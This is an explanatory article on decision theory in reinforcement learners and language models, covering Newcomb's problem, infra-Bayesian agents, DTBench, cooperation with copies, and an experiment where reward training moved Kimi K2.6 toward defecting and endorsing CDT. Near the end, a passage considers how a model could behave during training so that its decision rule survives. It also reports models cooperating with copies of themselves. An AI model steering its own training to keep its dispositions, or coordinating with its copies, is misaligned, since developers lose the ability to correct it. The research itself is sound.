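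Suppose a learner plays Newcomb's problem many times against a predictor that knows its policy but can't foresee individual random choices. If the learner takes one box with probability *p*, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability *p*. The average rewards are then

one box: 1,000,000*p*

two boxes: 1,000,000*p* + 1,000.

At *p* = 0.9, taking one box brings $900,000 on average and taking both boxes brings $901,000. The learner estimates that taking both is better, so *p* falls and the million becomes rarer. At *p* = 0.1, the averages are $100,000 and $101,000, so taking both still looks better. If the learner gradually stops experimenting, it ends up with $1,000 a round, although it could have had $1,000,000 a round by always taking one box.

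Bell and colleagues proved that a learner of this kind can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions all look best given that the learner follows it. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, so more training won't make the learner settle on it. They also found environments where the learner may never settle, and Death in Damascus shows how this can happen. A learner that nearly always goes to Aleppo survives 10% of the time there and 90% of the time on its rare visits to Damascus. It therefore switches to Damascus, and the survival rates reverse. The ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, but a learner that strongly favours whichever city looks better keeps overshooting that even split.

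These learners behave as causal decision theory (CDT) recommends, although nobody programmed it into them. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes this to how the learner randomizes. Once the policy is fixed, a separate random draw determines each action, so the action is correlated only with its own effects. If two copies shared their random draws, they would always act alike. In a twin Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection yields 0, the same kind of learner would then come to cooperate.

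### Planning for the worst environment in a set

An agent can avoid the learner's mistake by comparing whole policies instead of keeping a separate estimate for each action. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that does this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that can't describe their surroundings exactly. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every possible environment a probability, but an infra-Bayesian agent can also consider a set of environments without assigning them probabilities. It rates each policy by its lowest expected reward in any environment in the set, then picks the policy with the highest rating.

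Planning for the worst case can make an agent abandon its own plans as it learns more. Suppose a fair coin is flipped, and the agent's only other uncertainty is whether it is in environment A or B. On tails, the agent receives 10 in A and nothing in B. On heads, it can take a guaranteed 4, or gamble and receive nothing in A and 8 in B.

| Plan for heads | Average in A | Average in B | Worst case |
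|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe 4 | (½ × 10) + (½ × 4) = 7 | (½ × 0) + (½ × 4) = 2 | 2 |
| Gamble | (½ × 10) + (½ × 0) = 5 | (½ × 0) + (½ × 8) = 4 | 4 |

Before the toss, the agent plans to gamble. If it then sees heads and forgets about tails, gambling has a worst case of 0 and the safe option has a worst case of 4, so it changes its mind. The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this reversal by giving each environment an offset, *b*, which records the value of the possibilities that an observation has ruled out. The rating of a policy in one environment is

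λE(reward) + *b*,

where λ is the weight left on the possibilities that remain. After heads, λ is ½ in both environments, while *b* is 5 in A and 0 in B. The agent therefore gets the same worst cases as before, 2 and 4, and still gambles. (If the set contains only one environment, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.)

Aryal and colleagues first checked that their agent made the same choices as a Bayesian agent when they gave both the same probabilities. In four simple gambling problems, the two agents' results matched exactly.

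The infra-Bayesian agent then had to choose between two slot machines whose odds an unknown process reset every round. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always played the second machine, which guaranteed it at least 0.4 per round on average. At worst, it would earn an average of 0.3 less per round than the first machine would have paid, if the odds were 0.7 and 0.4. An agent that always played the first machine could earn 0.5 less than the second would have paid, if the odds were 0.3 and 0.8. Some Bayesian agents would choose the first machine because of their priors, but one that considered all the permitted odds equally likely would also choose the second.

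In the test on Newcomb's problem, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The predictor could read the agent's policy. If its accuracy is α and the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the average reward works out as

11 − 10α + (20α − 11)*p*.

This rises with *p* when α is above 0.55, so the agent should always take one box above that threshold and two boxes below it. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, the agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested. With a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxing earns an average of $9, compared with $2 for two-boxing. Aryal and colleagues report that the same method also finds the best policy in versions of Death in Damascus, including some that require randomizing.

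The agent beat the CDT calculation in Newcomb's problem because its designers had written into its model of the world that the prediction varied with its policy. Worst-case planning contributed little. Aryal and colleagues told the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn or be pessimistic about. Any program that compared policies using the same information would have done equally well.

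In a fourth test, the agent did have to learn which of two slot machines paid out 70% of the time and which paid out 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also had a small chance of costing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. Regret is how much less an agent won, on average, than the best policy would have won with full knowledge of the world.

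| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Pessimism protected the agent from a badly wrong prior but hurt its performance when most worlds were safe. The problems were also very small, with two machines and a handful of hypotheses, and nobody has yet scaled the method to anything like a modern AI system.

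### What DTBench measures

Language models differ from both kinds of agent because they learn from human writing, including the philosophical literature on Newcomb's problem, before anyone trains them with rewards. A model may therefore correctly state what every theory recommends and favor one of them when asked, but choose by some other method when it plays a game.

The Decision Theory Benchmark, DTBench, separates the first two of these. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 multiple-choice questions about situations where an agent's decision gives evidence about what similar agents will do. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them by hand. The 407 capability questions have objectively right answers, which a second expert checked, and random guessing would score 40% on them. The other 130 questions measure attitudes, such as whether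 a model recommends one-boxing, and have no agreed answers.

The capability part has become too easy for the best models. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% right as of 10 August 2026, or about 399 of the 407 questions. When Fable 5 refused to answer a question in the index, they used an answer from Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Mistakes about what the theories imply therefore can't explain much of what such a model does in Newcomb-like problems.

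More capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory (EDT) over CDT in their attitudes. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic found this in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, and that Oesterheld and others had found it in earlier models. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, reports a similar preference. It covers 15 leading models and 64 problems with systematically varied stories and payoffs. Across 5,760 answers, six per model for each problem, support for EDT averaged 84%.

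The thesis also found that the models answered 93.8% of questions about EDT correctly, but only 48.7% of questions about CDT. Some of their apparent preference may therefore come from a poor understanding of CDT, though that explanation doesn't fit a model that scores 98% on DTBench.

Attitude questions can be ambiguous too. In one, a programmer, Alice, asks her AI assistant to check a learning program, and the assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times. This counts as the "CDT" answer, but somebody who accepts EDT could easily think that Alice doesn't need a warning, so scores that include such questions may understate a model's support for EDT.

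A more basic limitation is that functional decision theory (FDT) usually gives the same answer as evidential decision theory (EDT) in these problems, so a model that favours one-boxing and cooperating with copies will look as if it follows EDT even if it favours FDT.

### One box, and smoking too

An informal test in early 2026 combined Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion because the latter is one of the few standard problems where FDT and the simplest form of EDT lead to different choices. The tester asked seven models for their "personal" answers to Newcomb's problem, and all of them took one box. Four were American (Gemini 3, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) and three were Chinese (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2).

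The tester later asked the models whether their answers would change if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. Qwen declined to answer when asked again, and the other four still took one box, though Gemini became much less confident.

Both EDT and FDT recommend switching to two-boxing unless the predictor is almost perfect. With 99% accuracy, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (0.01 × $1,001) = $1,010.01. One-boxing is better only above about 99.95% accuracy. Claude answered that one-boxing would still bring $1,001 instead of $1,000, which is right if the predictor never makes mistakes. Grok calculated values of about $990 and $1,010 but took one box anyway. The tester considered this more principled than switching, but no theory discussed so far recommends giving up about $20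 here, so Grok may have been repeating a familiar answer.

The answers to the smoking lesion problem showed a pattern that neither CDT nor simple EDT explains. Qwen again declined, and the other six models said they would smoke. Of those six, Kimi had low confidence and the other five were very confident.

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Smoke |
| Simple EDT | One box | Don't smoke |
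| FDT | One box | Smoke |
| The six models | One box | Smoke |

Some of the models mentioned functional decision theory (FDT) in their explanations. Later models name it more readily. When researchers asked which decision theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100.

The pattern fits FDT, but it is weak evidence that the models use FDT to make decisions. Both problems are famous, and the tester named them, so a model could give the most popular answer to each without applying any one theory. People who write about these problems online often favour both one-boxing and smoking. The tester also asked each model the questions in the same conversation, where an earlier answer can influence a later one, and asked too few times to measure how much the answers vary. Training on human ratings might also favour one-boxing, if raters find it more thoughtful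 or cooperative.

### Cooperation between similar models

Games test a model's choices more directly, although the models in these experiments still play for points. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers for each setting.

When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.

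Of the other three, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time. It cooperated less as the score rose further, and always defected at 100%. No standard decision theory recommends cooperating with a fairly similar player but not with an identical one.

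Most models that cooperated did so for selfish reasons. Kundu and colleagues used another model to search the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing one's own payoff was important in every model's reasoning, while concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. When the players were highly similar, up to 96% of the reasoning contained the argument that similar players will reach the same decision, so each should choose what is best for both.

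The better choice also depends on what the other player does when it doesn't match the model, which a similarity score leaves open. In Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, mutual cooperation brings 2 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Let *b* be the probability that the other player matches the model. Most models assumed that a player who didn't match would defect whatever the model did. Cooperating is then worth 2*b* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *b* is above ½. A few models assumed that a player who didn't match would do the opposite of what they did. Cooperating is then better only when *b* is above ¾, the same threshold as in the earlier calculation for an imperfect copy. These different assumptions may help explain why the models changed their choices at different scores.

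Kundu and colleagues turned the more common assumption into a theory of equilibrium. A shared strategy is in equilibrium if no player would gain by changing it, assuming each other player makes the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keeps to the strategy. At *b* = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player treats the others' choices as fixed. At *b* = 1, the players must use whichever shared strategy is best for all of them. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when *b* is above ½. They present the theory as a description of how the models reason and leave open whether that reasoning is rational, since a causal decision theorist would defect however similar the players were.

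*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos, ICML 2026) tested whether models cooperate with copies because they recognize themselves. In more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models, identity made no difference. Models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy. EDT implies this behaviour. FDT implies it only if the correlation comes from a shared way of deciding, which a model may assume when told that a stranger tends to choose as it does. The same instruction to be "rational" also pushed different models in opposite directions, so a prompt that mentions rationality may change which theory a model seems to follow.

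Models are much less sensitive to the source of a correlation. Kundu and colleagues told them that the similarity score came from one of ten tests, ranging from moral dilemmas to Newcomb-like problems. Two of the tests compared only random die rolls or coin tosses, so a high score on them doesn't help predict how the other player will act in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these two tests as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini and Claude cooperated about as much in response to random scores as to meaningful ones.

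The models also overestimated their similarity when they judged it themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, different models' answers agreed so rarely that models given the true agreement rate almost always defected. They averaged 1.02 points, where each player gets 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. When the models read each other's answers and reasoning, they rated their similarity much higher and averaged 1.62 points. They scored more because both sides overestimated their similarity and so cooperated more often. This cooperation is fragile, because a program that recognized the mistake could defect against them and score even higher.

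### Rewarding Kimi for defecting against itself

In 2026, researchers tested how reinforcement learning affects a model that starts out willing to cooperate with its copies. They used Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and one of the six that cooperated fully at 100% similarity in Bell and colleagues' study.

The experiment used 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between Kimi and another instance of the same model with the same prompt. In one, two stallholders at a one-day fair each decide whether to hold their prices or cut them. In another, both instances write a haiku, and the score depends on whether each poem mentions a river. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate", "defect" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognized the game. Each instance scored 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one cooperated,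 it lost 1 point, and the other gained 2 points in some prompts and 10 in others.

At each training step, the researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt. They scored each answer by its average result against the other 15. An answer's **advantage** is its score minus the group's average score. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

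Suppose that eight of the 16 answers cooperate and eight defect, and that a lone defector gets 2.

| Answer | Total against the other 15 | Average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | (7 × 1) + (8 × −1) = −1 | −0.07 | −0.57 |
| Defects | (8 × 2) + (7 × 0) = 16 | 1.07 | +0.57 |

The group's average is 0.5, so training makes defection more likely. The same happens with any mixture of the 16 answers, because under these payoffs a defector's total is always 17 points higher than a cooperator's. If all 16 cooperate, they score 1 each, every advantage is zero, and training changes nothing. But if one answer defects, it scores 2 and has an advantage of +1.06, while each cooperator has an advantage of −0.07. Training therefore leads from groups that score 1 each to groups that score 0 each, because it compares answers only within a group and never compares a cooperative group with a defecting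 one.

The same process leads the value-based learner to take both boxes. One policy produces all 16 answers, but each involves its own random draws, so one answer defecting doesn't make the others defect.

Kimi's written reasoning changed along with its choices. In the step 1 samples from the price-setting prompt, it wrote that slashing prices was better whatever the other stallholder did, but that an identical model would make the same choice, so it held its prices. It gave much the same argument at step 35. By step 70, when training ended, it still mentioned that the other player was a copy but dismissed this as irrelevant because neither could influence the other, and it slashed its prices.

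### From defecting to endorsing CDT

Training Kimi to defect in 32 games also changed its answers about decision theory. The researchers asked for the correct decision theory in 1,000 samples, and Kimi's answers named CDT 3.4 times as often after training as before. Before training, the answers that favored a different theory usually named FDT or updateless decision theory and seldom EDT.

They also gave Kimi the 130 attitude questions from DTBench. Its answers to 24 of them moved from supporting only EDT to supporting only CDT, 2 moved the other way, and 1 went from supporting neither theory to supporting CDT. The net shift from EDT to CDT was about 32% of the answers that had supported only EDT.

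Only three of the 24 questions involved a Prisoner's Dilemma against copies. Seven involved a predictor, eight several parties, and three a stag hunt (a game in which cooperating benefits a player only if the others cooperate too), while three were abstract. The change had therefore spread beyond the kind of game Kimi had trained on. The trained model still got just under 90% of the capability questions right, so the change was not a general loss of ability.

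Even so, the new opinion was not consistent. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi said yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. But when asked whether LessWrong, where most people favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it said no in all 20 samples both before and after training. In its reasoning, it came to agree that cooperation is rational. The model's stated views on decision theory thus depend heavily on how the question is asked, even after training has made its choices in the games uniform.

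At least two explanations of the results don't require Kimi to have adopted a causal decision rule. One is that writers often associate CDT with defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model that has learned to defect may have become more likely to write "CDT". This could account for some answers about theories, but it explains the answers to the seven questions about predictors less well.

Kimi might also have become more selfish. *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans) trained a model to maximize its own payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and then behaved more selfishly in unrelated tests, such as deciding how to divide money with someone. Greater selfishness would be a change in Kimi's goals, not its decision rule. Selfishness alone doesn't favour defecting against an exact copy, since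 a selfish evidential decision theorist would still cooperate, but it could affect Kimi's answers to the DTBench questions that involve several parties.

### Whether defecting was a mistake

Training did not necessarily make Kimi's decisions worse, because the copies in these games could act differently: each answer involved separate random draws. If Kimi knew that it cooperated exactly half the time, its choice on one occasion would be no evidence about the copy's choice, and EDT would recommend defecting.

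The recommendation depends on how uncertain the model is about itself. If it thinks it either always cooperates or always defects, its choice reveals the copy's, and EDT recommends cooperating. Suppose instead that it considers every cooperation rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Seeing itself cooperate then raises its probability that the copy cooperates to ⅔, and seeing itself defect lowers it to ⅓. When a lone defector gets 2, the expected payoffs are

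cooperate: (⅔ × 1) + (⅓ × −1) = ⅓

defect: (⅓ × 2) + (⅔ × 0) = ⅔.

So even an evidential decision theorist could defect here. One reader of the results, who prefers FDT, thinks FDT probably recommends defecting too.

Choosing a policy for all the copies at once gives a different answer. If every copy cooperates with probability *p* and a lone defector gets 2, each averages

*p*² + (2 − 1)*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*,

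so they should always cooperate. If a lone defector gets 10, the average is *p*² + 9*p*(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 8*p*². This is highest at *p* = 9/16, where it is about 2.5, so the copies do best by cooperating a little over half the time. Neither policy survives the training, which pushes *p* towards 0 in both cases and leaves every copy with nothing. By the standard that an updateless agent would use to choose its policy, the training clearly did harm.

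### Stability under training

The theorems about reflective stability concern changes that an agent would choose to make to itself, and Kimi did not choose its training. A program could lose a decision rule that it would never want to replace if somebody trained it in an environment that rewarded different choices. A CDT agent that expects predictors has reason to become more like a one-boxer, but training changed Kimi in the opposite direction, from mostly favouring one-boxing theories to being more like a causal agent.

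A model could protect its rule through its behaviour during training. If it always followed the policy it would want every instance with the same prompt to follow, it would cooperate every time when a lone defector gets 2, and training would have no defections to reinforce. This fails when a lone defector gets 4, because the best shared policy is then to cooperate 75% of the time, so the model must sometimes defect, and training rewards it whenever it does. Language models are also poor at choosing with a precise probability, so a developer might have to give the model an outside source of random numbers.

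Developers could also instruct the model to use CDT during the games, so that it associates causal reasoning with the instruction and doesn't keep using it when the instruction is removed. But this could make defection common enough for training to reinforce it more widely. Nobody has yet tested these remedies on the Kimi set-up.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can shift both a model's choices and its stated decision theory, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers trained one model on games that closely copied the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, and chose a scoring method that would reveal the effect with little compute. Companies are unlikely to train their models on such games directly. When models work together or compete in more realistic tasks, success may depend much less on causal reasoning, so the pressure towards CDT could be far weaker. But companies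 may do far more of this training than the 70 steps Kimi received. Later training towards a particular decision procedure might also easily reverse the effect.
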